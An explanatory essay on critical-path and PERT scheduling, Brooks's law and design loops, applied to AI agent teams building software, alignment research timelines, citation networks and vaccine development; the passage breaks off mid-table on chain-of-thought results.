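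A task's slack is its latest start minus its earliest start, which is how long the team can put it off without delaying the finishing date. Kelley and Walker call this "float". In the table, "day 2" means the end of day 2.

| Task | Duration | Earliest start | Latest start | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (framing) | 2 days | day 0 | day 0 | 0 |
| B (experiment) | 3 days | day 2 | day 2 | 0 |
| C (experiment) | 3 days | day 2 | day 2 | 0 |
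| D (experiment) | 4 days | day 2 | day 8 | 6 days |
| E (analysis) | 2 days | day 5 | day 5 | 0 |
| F (follow-up) | 5 days | day 7 | day 7 | 0 |
| G (write-up) | 1 day | day 12 | day 12 | 0 |

Only task D has slack. It could start six days late, or take ten days instead of four, and the project would still finish on day 13. A day's delay to any other task delays the project by a day.

Large projects have far more slack than this one. Kelley and Walker found that only about 10% of the jobs were critical, both in building a chemical plant and in overhauling one.

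### Buying time on the critical path

Managers can often shorten a task by paying for overtime, more people or better equipment. Kelley and Walker give each task a normal duration, which is the cheapest, and a crash duration, which is the shortest possible. They usually assume the cost rises in a straight line as the task is shortened from one to the other. A computer then finds the cheapest schedule for each possible finishing date.

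Suppose the team can shorten B and C by up to two days each for $400 a day, F by up to two days for $1,000 a day, and A by one day for $1,500. It can also shorten D for $100 a day, but that would waste money because D has slack. The team has to shorten B and C together, so each day saved there costs $800.

| Finish | What the team speeds up | Total extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| day 13 | nothing | $0 |
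| day 12 | B and C by one day | $800 |
| day 11 | B and C by two days | $1,600 |
| day 10 | also F by one day | $2,600 |
| day 9 | F by two days | $3,600 |
| day 8 | also A by one day | $5,100 |

Each further day costs at least as much as the one before, and no amount of money gets the project below eight days.

Kelley and Walker first tested the method on the construction of a $10 million chemical plant, which they divided into 393 jobs. The computer produced a schedule two months shorter than the official one at no extra cost, and calculated that spending 1% more on direct costs such as labor and materials would save another two months. DuPont didn't run the project by this schedule, so the four-month saving was only a forecast, and Kelley and Walker suspected that the first two months came from padding or errors in the official estimate. Seven of the 156 deliveries were critical, and the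 ordinary schedulers had missed three of them.

Kelley and Walker reported results from DuPont's plant in Louisville, which had to stop production for maintenance. The average shutdown fell from 125 hours to 93, mainly because of better planning, and they expected it to fall to 78 once workers sped up the critical jobs. This is a before-and-after comparison by the people who invented the method, but it's still plausible evidence that a team can go for years without noticing that its projects take much longer than their span.

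The critical path method calculates dates as if there were always enough workers. In one case the schedule needed 27 mechanics, but only eight were available. Rearranging the jobs to suit them lengthened the schedule by about 20%, so more than tripling the crew would have cut the time by only about a sixth.

A second chain almost as long as the critical path also limits the gains from shortening that path, as Mathlib's contributors found. VirtusLab's *Critical Path*, a guide to faster software builds, adds that speeding up a task outside the critical path sometimes helps in practice, because the task may be competing with critical ones for the same processor or network.

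### Why uncertain durations make a project longer

The Navy built PERT to track the Polaris missile programme, which involved about 3,000 contractors and agencies. Much of the work was research and development, so nobody could give firm durations. Planners using PERT estimate an optimistic, a most likely and a pessimistic duration for each task. They usually calculate the expected duration by adding the optimistic figure, the pessimistic figure and four times the most likely figure, then dividing by six. A task that might take 3, 4 or 11 days has an expected duration of 5 days. They then find the critical path as if each task would take exactly its expected time.

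Kelley and Walker pointed out that PERT's use of average durations makes its dates too early, because a task with several inputs has to wait for the last of them. Suppose two parallel tasks each take 5 or 15 days, independently and with equal chance, and the next task needs both. Each takes 10 days on average, so PERT would put the next task's start at day 10. But in three of the four equally likely combinations, at least one task takes 15 days, so the average wait is (5 + 15 + 15 + 15)/4 = 12.5 days.

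The delay grows as more tasks have to finish together.

| Parallel tasks | Chance that all take 5 days | Average wait for the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10 days |
| 2 | 25% | 12.5 days |
| 3 | 12.5% | 13.75 days |
| 5 | 3.1% | 14.7 days |
| 10 | 0.1% | 15.0 days |

If the same two tasks run one after the other, they take 20 days on average, which matches the PERT estimate. A fast task can make up for a slow one only when they run in sequence. The longer average wait for parallel tasks also assumes that their durations are independent. If one cause, such as a late supplier, slows both parallel tasks at once, the average wait is only 10 days.

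In the seven-task project, suppose B and C each independently take either one day or five, with equal probability. Each still takes three days on average, but the slower of the two takes four on average, so the project's average finish moves from day 13 to day 14.

Slack calculated from average durations can also mislead. Suppose D usually takes two days but has a 10% chance of going wrong and taking 22. Its average is still four days, so its calculated slack is still six. But when D takes 22 days, the project takes 25, which raises the project's average duration from 13 days to 14.2. In research, where an experiment can overrun by a large factor, a task like D may well deserve as much attention as the critical path.

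Kelley and Walker suggested using the full range of possible durations instead of the averages. That corrects the dates, but they couldn't find a satisfactory way to define how critical a task is when the critical path depends on chance. Planners today often simulate a project thousands of times and count how often each task falls on the longest chain. In the example with B and C, each is critical in three cases out of four.

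It's hard to tell how much PERT helped the Navy. The Project Management Institute article *They wrote the book* cites a 1959 paper in which Vice Admiral Raborn credited PERT with saving a year on Polaris, but Raborn ran the programme and had good reason to praise its methods. The political scientist Harvey Sapolsky argued in *The Polaris System Development* (1972) that PERT did little to manage the programme and mostly protected it from outside interference.

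### How far extra people can compress a software project

A crash duration is an estimate of how much faster a task can go with more people. In software, the best-known warning about such estimates is Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of an IBM operating system, proposed it in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). He argued that existing staff have to train the newcomers, someone has to divide the tasks again, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. Five people form 10 pairs who may need to talk, and ten people form 45.

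Training alone can produce the effect. Suppose five newcomers join a team of five programmers. The newcomers take four weeks to learn the job, and teaching them takes half of the programmers' time. During those four weeks the team does 10 person-weeks of useful work instead of 20. If the original five had ten weeks of work left, the larger team finishes in eight weeks. If they had four weeks left, the larger team finishes in five. The newcomers save time only if the original five had more than six weeks of work left.

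Tarek Abdel-Hamid reached a similar conclusion in *The Dynamics of Software Project Staffing* (1989), using a simulation based on a NASA project. In the simulation, adding people to the late project always raised its cost but didn't always delay it further. This result depends on the simulation's assumptions, and Brooks offered his law as a deliberate oversimplification.

Studies of open-source software disagree about how team size affects productivity. Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2016), in *From Aristotle to Ringelmann*, studied 58 projects and found that output per developer falls as teams grow. Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014) had found that it rises. Neither study tests Brooks's law directly, because most of these projects had no deadline.

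COCOMO, a model for estimating the cost of software, puts a number on how far a schedule can shrink. Barry Boehm published it in *Software Engineering Economics* (1981), based on 63 completed projects. For small teams doing familiar work, it estimates the normal schedule as

duration in months = 2.5 × (effort in person-months)^0.38

A project of 100 person-months should take seven people about 14 months. A project of 1,000 person-months should take 29 people about 35 months, so ten times the work takes only 2.4 times as long.

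The model treats 75% of the normal schedule as the practical minimum, which is just under 11 months for the 100 person-month project. In the original version, compressing the schedule that far adds 23% to the effort, so the team grows from seven people to about eleven to save a quarter of the time.

This minimum describes what teams of human programmers had managed by 1981. It isn't a span, because nobody derived it from a graph of tasks. A set of completed projects also leaves out those that collapsed under an impossible schedule, and it gives little evidence about methods nobody had tried. The model can also fail on new data. In *An Empirical Validation of Software Cost Estimation Models*, Chris Kemerer (1987) applied it to 15 business projects and found an average error in estimated effort of about 600%. He concluded that organizations need to recalibrate such models with their own data.

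### Rework and loops

The critical path method requires a graph without loops, but design work contains many. The size of an aircraft's wings depends on the weight of its engines, and the engines it needs depend on the drag of its wings. Engineers have to guess one, design the other, then correct the guess.

A design structure matrix can record which tasks depend on information from others. Donald Steward introduced the method in *The Design Structure System* (1981). The matrix lists the same tasks down the side and along the top, and a cross means that the task in that row needs information from the task in that column.

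| | Requirements | Wings | Engines | Flight test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | – | | | |
| Wings | × | – | × | |
| Engines | × | × | – | |
| Flight test | | × | × | – |

If a project has no loops, planners can order the tasks so that every cross lies below the diagonal, which means each task needs only tasks listed before it. Here the wings and engines depend on each other, so putting either one first leaves a cross above the diagonal. That cross marks a guess that somebody may have to revise.

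How long the loop takes depends on how much rework each revision causes in the other task. Suppose the wings and the engines each take ten days to design, and every change to one forces the other team to redo half as much work. If both teams start at once, their rounds last 10, 5, 2.5 days and so on, for a total of 20 days and 40 team-days of work. If the engine team waits for the first wing design and the teams then take turns, the design takes 30 days and 30 team-days of work. Working in parallel saves a third of the time but adds a third to the work.

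If each change instead forces the other team to redo 80% as much work, the parallel plan takes 50 days, and at 100% it never ends. Reducing rework, for example by agreeing early how the wings will attach to the engines, can therefore save more time than adding people to either team.

A project's dependency graph can show every round of the design loop as a separate task only after the project is over, because nobody knows beforehand how many rounds there will be. A planner can merge the loop into a single task called "design wings and engines", but then has to guess how long it will take.

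### Software built by teams of AI agents

In 2026 several companies described software projects in which many AI agents worked at once. The accounts come mostly from the builders, who sell the models or tools involved. None of the companies repeated a whole project with different numbers of agents, so the accounts are better evidence of where work got stuck than of how much the extra agents helped.

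| Project | Agents at once | Time | Size | Where work became serial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler (Anthropic) | 16 | two weeks | 100,000 lines | every agent met the same bug |
| Web browser (Cursor) | about 2,000 at peak | about one week | over 1 million lines | locks, a single reviewer, rounds that waited for the slowest agent |
| Port of Bun to Rust (Anthropic) | 64 during translation | 11 days, then 14 weeks to a stable release | 535,496 lines translated | compiler errors, probably review |

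Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Anthropic's Claude model wrote a compiler, a program that turns code in the language C into processor instructions. The agents chose their own tasks, and each left a file in a shared folder to show what it was working on. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost about $20,000.

At first the compiler failed hundreds of separate tests, so each agent could fix a different one. The work became serial when the agents tried to compile the Linux operating system. This was a single pass-or-fail test, so there was only one failure to investigate. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes.

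Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled most of the Linux files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If Linux then failed, the fault had to lie in that selection. The agents, which had been short of separate tasks, could now look for different bugs in different files. Some bugs appeared only when Claude's compiler compiled both files in a particular pair, and those needed a further round of tests.

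COCOMO's formulas give about 22 months for a program of this length, with a minimum of about 16, but the agents took two weeks. Their compiler was unfinished. It still relied on GCC for some steps and produced slow code, and new features often broke old ones. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that COCOMO's minimum reflects the speed of human programmers more than any required order among the tasks. The agents still needed a form of the training time Brooks described, because every session began with no memory of the project, and Carlini reports that they spent significant time orienting themselves.

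Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, used a much larger team of agents to build a web browser. In Cursor's first design, agents claimed tasks in a shared file that only one of them could change at a time. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that 20 agents slowed to the throughput of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting for the file. They also avoided difficult tasks.

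In the next design, one agent planned and others coded, working in rounds. Lin found in *Towards self-driving codebases* that everyone had to wait for the slowest worker. The same effect appears in the example of tasks that take 5 or 15 days, but here there were many more tasks to wait for. Cursor then let planners hand out new tasks continuously. It also removed an agent that checked and combined all finished work, because hundreds of workers were queuing for it.

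Requiring every change to be free of errors also made agents wait, because one small mistake could stop the whole system while many of them rushed to fix it. Cursor chose to tolerate a steady rate of small errors so that agents could keep working without waiting for one another. Lin notes that this probably requires a final pass to clean up the code before release, so some of the waiting moves to the end of the project.

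Agents sometimes worked around dependencies on their own. In the interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), Lin describes an agent that needed the browser's JavaScript engine before other agents had finished it. The agent installed an existing engine as a temporary replacement and kept working.

The number of commits, or changes saved to the code, is a poor measure of progress here. Lin's later article gives a peak of about 1,000 commits an hour, while in the interview he speaks of thousands. Willison counted nearly 30,000 in the whole project, which would average only about 180 an hour even if they were all made in a single week. The browser could display real pages, but slowly and with JavaScript turned off. Goldman (2026) reports in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* that Cursor's chief executive said it "kind of works".

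The port of Bun shows more clearly what happens after the agents finish writing code. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. Its developers had written it in the language Zig and wanted to move it to Rust, which prevents many memory errors automatically. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Bun, 2026) discloses that Anthropic has owned the project since December 2025 and that Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used an unreleased Claude model for much of the work.

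Bun's port from Zig to Rust took 11 days and about 50 automated workflows. In Sumner's account, quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, four groups of 16 agents translated 535,496 lines in about two days, and every commit went through two hostile reviews. So many agents could work in parallel probably because the Zig version already defined what each part should do. An agent could translate one file without waiting for the others to be finished.

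None of the translated code compiled at first, and Sumner has said that the compiler reported more than 16,000 errors at one point. Agents spent about 12 more hours fixing errors one crate at a time, where a crate is a unit that Rust compiles as a whole. Crates can't depend on each other in loops, so they can be ordered by their dependencies. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an unsigned analysis of the project's history, finds that the agents got 96 crates to compile in tiers. Translating the code and fixing compiler errors took only about two and a half of the 11 days. Preparation, trial runs and checking presumably took most of the rest.

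The port of Bun to Rust ran from 3 to 14 May and cost $165,000, according to Lockwood's *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (2026). No stable release had followed by late July. The number of open change requests from the project's AI account rose from 1,277 on 9 July to 2,475 on 27 July, so agents were proposing changes faster than the project was accepting or rejecting them. Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* lists the release dates that slipped, starting with 7 July.

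The stable version came out on 20 August (Bun, 2026, *Bun 1.4*), 109 days after the port began. The port itself took 11 of those days. If the agents had finished instantly and everything else had taken as long, users would have had the stable version about 10% sooner. The other 98 days included work besides checking the port, because the release also added features and fixed over 2,900 issues. The new code was also in use before the stable release. On 19 July, Willison (2026) found it inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which runs on a very large number of computers.

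## How could the critical path of a research programme be estimated?

Researchers don't know most of a programme's tasks when they begin, so they can't work out its critical path from a plan. People who argue about how fast a field can move often use a rough model instead. One such model comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend.

### A toy model with a 25-year span

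In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supposes that solving alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into 5-year pieces that different people can do at the same time. The other 100 form four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people are available.

The work is 1,000 years. The span is 25 years because the four long pieces can run at the same time. The parallelism is therefore 1,000/25 = 40.

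With 40 people, the lower bound is 25 years and the greedy upper bound is about 49. The team can finish in 25 years if four people start the long pieces immediately while the other 36 do the 180 short ones in five rounds. If everyone starts with short pieces, nobody begins a long one until year 20, and the programme takes 45 years. With 184 people or more, every piece has its own person from the start, and the programme still takes 25 years.

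Soares uses the model to criticize research that helps alignment but also brings powerful AI closer. Suppose such AI is 26 years away, and a project would complete all 900 person-years of the divisible research but bring the AI two years closer. The project would remove nine-tenths of the work, but it would leave only 24 years for pieces that take 25 years.

The 25-year figure is an assumption, and Soares says that his real model is more complex. He supports the general idea with general relativity and Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, which he thinks each needed someone to spend years reworking the basic concepts. He also thinks a field sometimes has to wait for a new generation to see past its flawed concepts. He expects that many people can share the work of observing how AI systems behave, but not the work of finding the right concepts.

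Soares also gives a more realistic version of the short pieces, in which 1,800 people take ten years because only a tenth of them do the job correctly, and they do so only half the time. That is 18,000 person-years for 900 of useful research. If the people on the long pieces also wasted half their time, the span would double to 50 years, though he doesn't apply this correction to them.

Readers of the post questioned the shape of the graph more than its numbers. One objection was that the model assumes somebody already knows which problems deserve the time, when that knowledge may come from the parallel research. In the toy model, no long piece depends on a short one. If a long piece did, the span would be 30 years, and finishing that short piece early would help.

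Another objection was that Soares took his examples from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering sped up a great deal in wartime. Someone replied that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows how to do it even in principle, but that many engineers could work in parallel once a framework existed. A third reader suggested that rough practical know-how might be enough to align AI systems of about human ability, which could then help with the remaining work. That route might have a much shorter span. These arguments don't settle whether the span is closer to five years or fifty.

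### Do researchers "stack"?

In a later post, *AI alignment researchers don't (seem to) stack*, Soares argues that adding people to the field hasn't sped up its existing projects. Researchers "stack" if a team four times as large finishes in about a quarter of the time. Soares observes that talented newcomers to alignment usually start their own research direction. In a dependency graph, they add routes to the goal instead of dividing the tasks on one route.

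In the online discussion *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, Nathan Helm-Burger thinks the field may have been too small. From his experience in academia, he estimates a chance of between 1 in 200 and 1 in 1,000 that two competent researchers think about a new problem in a similar way and get on well enough to make each other more productive.

Ten newcomers form 45 pairs. If each pair independently has a 0.1% to 0.5% chance of matching, the chance of at least one match is about 4% to 20%. A hundred newcomers form 4,950 pairs, which should give about 5 to 25 matches. On these guesses, researchers would begin to stack as the field grew, but most would still work separately.

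Another participant, Brendan Long, suggests relieving researchers of chores and giving them experts to answer their questions. This would shorten the tasks on the critical path without dividing them. Helm-Burger proposes a hundred or a thousand small teams, in the hope that about 1% succeed. His plan would increase the number of attempts, and its effect on speed depends on how many different routes there are.

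### Measuring chains of citations

Scientific papers cite earlier papers, so a citation network looks like a ready-made dependency graph. Its longest path gives a depth, and the publication dates give a time.

Garfield, Sher and Torpie (1964), in *The Use of Citation Data in Writing the History of Science*, tried this with the history of DNA. They identified the papers behind 40 milestones, dating from 1820 to 1962, in Isaac Asimov's popular book *The Genetic Code*. They drew one network from Asimov's account and another from the papers' citations. Hummon and Doreian (1989), in *Connectivity in a Citation Network*, found that the longest path in the citation network had 10 links.

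Hummon and Doreian also introduced main path analysis, a method for finding the busiest route through a network. In one common version, a link's score is the number of complete paths that pass through it, and the main path is the one with the highest total score. In the seven-task project from earlier, the links E–F and F–G score 2 each, because two of the three paths use them, and every other link scores 1. The path A-B-E-F-G scores 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 6, while A-D-G scores 2.

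Here the main path is also a critical path, but only by coincidence. If task D took 40 days instead of 4, the critical path would be A-D-G, at 43 days, and the main path would stay the same. Price and Evans (2025), in *Understanding Main Path Analysis*, note that finding a main path is the same calculation as finding a critical path, with the scores in place of durations. But the scores count routes and contain no information about time.

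Price and Evans tested the method on artificial networks and more than twenty real ones. The path with the most links gave much the same result as the traditional main path and was simpler to find. Any single path left out many papers that were about as important as those on it, so they recommend looking at every paper that lies on a longest path.

The main path that Hummon and Doreian found for DNA has nine links. The table uses the earlier year where they give two.

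| Paper | Year | Years since the previous paper |
|---|---|---|
| Miescher | 1871 | – |
| Kossel | 1886 | 15 |
| Levene, Mori and London | 1929 | 43 |
| Avery, MacLeod and McCarty | 1944 | 15 |
| Chargaff | 1947 | 3 |
| Chargaff | 1950 | 3 |
| Watson and Crick | 1953 | 3 |
| Ochoa | 1955 | 2 |
| Hurwitz | 1960 | 5 |
| Nirenberg and Matthaei | 1961 | 1 |

The whole path took 90 years, and almost half of that is the gap between Kossel and Levene. The last six links took 17 years, or just under three years each. At that pace, all nine would have taken about 26 years. Calendar gaps include years when few people were interested or nobody would fund the work, so they usually overestimate the span.

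But some of the waiting may have been necessary. Watson and Crick relied on Maurice Wilkins's X-ray studies, which lie just off the main path and cite none of the earlier milestones. The network contains no physics from before Wilkins, so it can't show how long biologists would have had to wait for the X-ray technique anyway.

### Citations that aren't dependencies

Garfield and colleagues compared citations with Asimov's historical account, which identified 43 dependencies between milestones. Citations matched 28 of these, including some that ran through an intermediate paper, and left about a third unmatched. Another 31 links, just over half of all the citation links, did not appear in Asimov's account. Asimov may have overlooked some real dependencies, so we can't count all 31 as errors.

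Authors cite papers for many reasons other than needing them. In *Transitive reduction of citation networks*, Clough, Gollings and colleagues (2013) removed every direct citation between two papers that were also linked by a longer chain of citations. For example, if paper C cites A and B, and B cites A, they removed C's citation of A. This removed about 80% of the citations in a large collection of theoretical physics papers, but only about 15% of those between US patents. One physics paper went from 1,641 citations to three. Clough and colleagues suggest that physicists often cite a standard work that influenced them only through later papers, whereas patent applicants have no reason to cite the same information twice.

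This cleaning doesn't improve an estimate of depth because, as with Mathlib's redundant imports, the longest path never uses a link that a longer route could replace. Unnecessary citations do harm when no longer route connects the same two papers, because a single one can join two unrelated chains. A search for the longest path is especially likely to pick up these citations, since they make paths longer.

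Treating a whole paper as one task can also join unrelated chains, as Mathlib's files do. *SciPaths* (Chamoun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a paper that released both a dataset and an AI assistant. Earlier work that was essential for one may have been irrelevant to the other.

*The Scientific Contribution Graph* (Jansen, 2026) avoids this by splitting papers into individual contributions. A language model extracted about 6 million contributions from 655,000 papers and linked them to their prerequisites with 36 million arrows. Two other language models checked a sample, and one classed 4% of the arrows as wrong, the other 12%. If errors are independent, a randomly chosen chain of ten arrows has a 28% to 64% chance of being entirely correct. The longest chain in the graph would probably do worse, because a search for the longest chain favours wrong arrows that lengthen chains.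 A separate manual check of prerequisites found some dependencies reversed, which can also create loops.

Even a correct arrow doesn't show whether another prerequisite would have done instead. Price and Evans's artificial networks suggest this can matter a lot. In networks of about 100,000 points, the longest path between the two ends averaged about 622 links and the shortest about 90. The depth would be about 622 if every paper needed everything it cited, but only about 90 if any one of its references were enough. The gap may be smaller or larger in real networks, and we can't tell from a citation list alone which reading is right.

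Citation paths probably overstate the number of steps overall, but they can also understate it, because authors rarely cite textbook knowledge, failed experiments or practical skills learned from colleagues.

### Asking experts to work backwards

A historian or an expert can judge whether a discovery needed an earlier result. Chamoun and colleagues asked five machine-learning researchers to do this for 262 published contributions. The researchers listed an earlier contribution only if the new one would have been impossible "in its claimed form" without it. Each list took 45 to 60 minutes.

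In a pilot with eight papers, pairs of experts agreed on about 74% of the contributions they listed. That is quite good for one step back, but a critical path has many steps. If two experts had an independent 74% chance of agreeing on each link, they would agree on every link of a five-link chain only about 22% of the time. Chamoun and colleagues accept that several lists may be valid for the same result.

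The test is also better at showing what a particular route required than what the result required. A measurement in its published form might have needed a particular telescope, while a different instrument could have given the same answer two years earlier. Historical tracing therefore tends to overstate the span, because the route people took may not have been the shortest. It can also understate the span, because historians leave out failures and minor technical advances that held everyone up.

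Predicting what a future result will need is harder. Chamoun and colleagues gave language models a description of each result and asked what it would need. The best model found about a quarter of the contributions on the experts' lists, and only 16% of its suggestions matched an item on them. Jansen set an easier test, in which models ranked 100 candidate prerequisites for a technology. On technologies published after the models' training data ended, an older model scored 0.14 and the best model scored 0.48. Random ranking would score 0.12 and a perfect ranking would score 1. Newer models may do better, but they would have to improve a great deal before anyone could trust them to map a long chain of prerequisites.

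Experts on a research programme also have to estimate durations, and people tend to guess too low. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students expected to take 34 days on average and took about 55. Even when they assumed that everything would go as badly as possible, their average guess was 49 days. Expert estimates of a whole programme are probably too low as well, both because experts underestimate the tasks they can list and because they leave out tasks they can't foresee.

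### Adding up the shortest possible experiments

One way to estimate the length of a chain of dependent experiments is to add up the least time each could take, leaving out years spent waiting for money or staff. Cells need time to grow, and patients need time to recover or fall ill, whatever the budget.

The main trial of Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine included two waits that more staff could not have shortened. Volunteers received two doses 21 days apart, and the US regulator, the FDA, wanted a median of at least two months' observation after the second dose. These waits come to about 82 days. The trial began on 27 July 2020 and the FDA authorized the vaccine on 11 December, 137 days later. The remaining time, about 55 days, went on recruiting volunteers, analyzing the data and reviewing the application, all of which more staff might have shortened.

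The trial also had to wait for volunteers to catch the disease, because Pfizer planned its final analysis for after 164 had caught it. Spending more on recruiting volunteers can shorten this wait, since twice as many produce cases about twice as fast. Adding volunteers doesn't shorten the 21 days between doses, although a calendar shows both as waiting time.

The sum of the minimum times for a given sequence of experiments is a lower bound on how long that sequence will take, because it leaves out failures, hand-overs and steps that nobody thought of. The programme may still reach its goal sooner if a quicker experiment can replace a slow one. For example, regulators approve each year's updated flu vaccine without waiting for a new trial of how well it prevents disease.

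### What a sudden surge of resources shows

A programme that suddenly gets almost all the money and people it can use is the closest thing to a direct test of a span. COVID-19 vaccines are the best recent example. The fastest new vaccine before 2020, for mumps, took about four years to develop. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and several countries authorized vaccines that December.

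In *Developing Covid-19 Vaccines at Pandemic Speed* (2020), Lurie, Saville and colleagues describe how this differs from the usual process. A company normally waits for the results of one phase before paying for the next, since most candidates fail. In the pandemic, governments and other funders paid companies to prepare later trials and start manufacturing before the earlier results were in. This was speculation in the sense used earlier, and the funders bore the loss if a vaccine failed. Merck, for instance, abandoned both its candidates in January 2021 after disappointing early trials.

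An estimate of the span based on past vaccines would have been four years or more, but the surge showed that under one year was possible. A successful surge therefore sets an upper limit on the span of the remaining work.

The vaccine's eleven months are much weaker evidence of the span from the beginning of the field. Researchers had already learned how to stop the body from reacting badly to artificial RNA, and work on related viruses had shown how to hold the vaccine's target protein in a useful shape. Some of that research was 15 years old. An estimate that starts in January 2020 omits this work, so applying the eleven months to a field without such foundations would greatly underestimate its span.

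People also remember successful surges more than failed ones. In 1984 the US health secretary hoped to have an AIDS vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Researchers have since spent billions of dollars, and there is still no effective vaccine. A failed surge gives no upper limit on the length of the critical path. Even a successful one shows only what people could do with the tools they had for dividing and recombining work, which Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls "parallelization technology".

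### Several routes to the same result

These methods are mostly designed to find one chain, as if research were a program in which every task needs all its inputs. In research, a task may need only one of several possible inputs.

Uncertainty has a different effect when only one of several parallel tasks has to finish. In an earlier example, ten parallel tasks each took 5 or 15 days with equal probability, and a team that needed all ten waited 15 days on average. If any one of the ten is enough, the team waits 5.01 days on average.

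Research routes can also fail. Suppose a laboratory wants a new material and knows three ways to look for it. Method A takes six years and always works. Method B takes two years and method C takes three, but each has only a 50% chance of working, and the laboratory can't tell whether a method has worked until it is finished. The table assumes that B and C succeed or fail independently and that all work stops at the first success.

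| Plan | Average time | Average work |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 6 years | 6 team-years |
| B, then C, then A | 5 years | 5 team-years |
| All three at once | 3.25 years | 7.75 team-years |

If the laboratory tries all three methods at once, it has a 50% chance of finishing in two years, a 25% chance of finishing in three and a 25% chance of finishing in six. The average time is 1 + 0.75 + 1.5 = 3.25 years. Someone who later studied only the successful method would report a span of two, three or six years, depending on which method succeeded.

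More routes like B would bring the average closer to two years, but never below it. They would also help less if their failures had a common cause. If B and C always succeeded or failed together, running all three at once would take four years on average instead of 3.25.

The Manhattan Project gained from studying two designs for a plutonium bomb at once. Its scientists first planned to fire one piece of plutonium at another, as in a gun, while a smaller group studied how to crush a ball of plutonium with explosives. In 1944 they found that plutonium from their reactors would react too early in a gun, so they moved most of their effort to the second design, which they tested in July 1945. The smaller group's head start probably saved them time.

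Results also add tasks to the plan. Suppose each experiment has a 40% chance of showing that another experiment of the same length is needed before the next planned step, and the extra experiment carries the same risk. Each planned experiment then becomes an average of 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7, experiments, so a chain of ten one-month experiments takes nearly 17 months on average. This resembles the loop between wings and engines, except that the researchers may not know in advance where the loops are.

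### Estimating a range

A planner can combine the methods to get a range, since they err in different directions. The planner first has to specify the starting date, what people know on that date, and what counts as finished. For example, a vaccine programme could count as finished when it has a promising molecule, a successful trial or a billion doses.

Several experts should then work backwards from the goal independently, listing what each task needs and marking whether all the inputs are necessary or any one will do. If two experts disagree about the graph, the planner should keep both versions, because averaging them may produce a programme that neither expert believes in.

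Each task also needs a range of durations, a chance of failure and a chance of creating further tasks. The low end of the range comes from minimum experiment times and the high end from calendar times in similar past projects, though a task nobody has attempted may take longer than any of these. The experts should also note which failures are likely to happen together.

A computer can then simulate the programme thousands of times, assuming unlimited workers. The only change to the forward pass is that a task that needs just one of its inputs starts when the first of them succeeds, rather than after the last one finishes.

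Suppose one expert describes the three methods for finding a material as above. A second thinks B and C each have only a 20% chance of working, and that A takes ten years and has an 80% chance of working. The last column gives both experts equal weight.

| Time to success | First expert | Second expert | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 50% | 20% | 35% |
| 3 years | 25% | 16% | 20.5% |
| 6 years | 25% | 0% | 12.5% |
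| 10 years | 0% | 51.2% | 25.6% |
| No listed method works | 0% | 12.8% | 6.4% |

The estimate is two to ten years, with about a 6% chance that no listed method works. No single average can summarise this estimate, because the runs that never succeed have no finishing time. In the table, the experts disagree most about method A, so a short study of A would narrow the range more than further debate about B or C.

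The planner should test the procedure on finished programmes, giving the experts only what people knew when each one began. This is difficult because the experts may remember how the programmes turned out. If a team finished sooner than the bottom of the estimated range, the range was too high. But if a team finished later than the top, the range may still have been right, because the team may have been short of people or money.

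Even a wide estimate of the span can be enough to decide whether to hire. In Soares's model, 40 people need at least 25 years to do 1,000 person-years of work. If the span is between 10 and 20 years, the shortage of people is the tighter limit, and a larger team could finish sooner. If the span is between 30 and 60 years, only a shorter route or faster work on the critical path will reduce the minimum time. If the estimate runs from 10 to 60 years, the planner can't tell which case applies, and it may be worth using the first year or two to find out.

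## How well do groups of language-model agents use parallel structure?

Groups of AI agents are easier to study than research programmes because researchers can give the same task to one agent and to several kinds of team, then compare the results. Even a single language model has work and span, which affect what a team can add.

### Serial depth in a single model

Most language models are transformers, neural networks made of a stack of layers. A model writes text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and makes one pass through the stack for each new token. Within a layer, all the input tokens can be processed at the same time. But each layer needs the output of the layer below, so the longest chain of dependent steps in one pass is as long as the stack. The open model Qwen-2.5-7B has 28 layers, and the larger Qwen-2.5-32B has 64. Making the layers wider adds work to a pass but doesn't lengthen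 this chain.

A model can get more depth by writing out its intermediate steps before it answers, called chain of thought. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass, so a 64-layer model that writes 500 tokens can apply up to 32,000 layers in sequence. The passes have to run one after another, so the extra depth takes more time.

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) tested how much difference this makes. The two Qwen models and Llama-3.1-8B answered up to 800 questions from each of five standard test sets. They did so twice, once with a limit of 32 to 256 tokens, which left little or no room for written reasoning, and once with up to 2,048 tokens and a request to reason step by step.

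Written reasoning raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH, but by at most 4.6 points on two sets of multiple-choice questions that mostly test knowledge. The table shows how Qwen-2.5-32B did on problems that need different numbers of steps.

| Steps in the solution | MATH, short answer | MATH, written reasoning | GSM8K, short answer | GSM8K, written reasoning |
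|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.5% | 88.3% | 54.2% | 97.9% |
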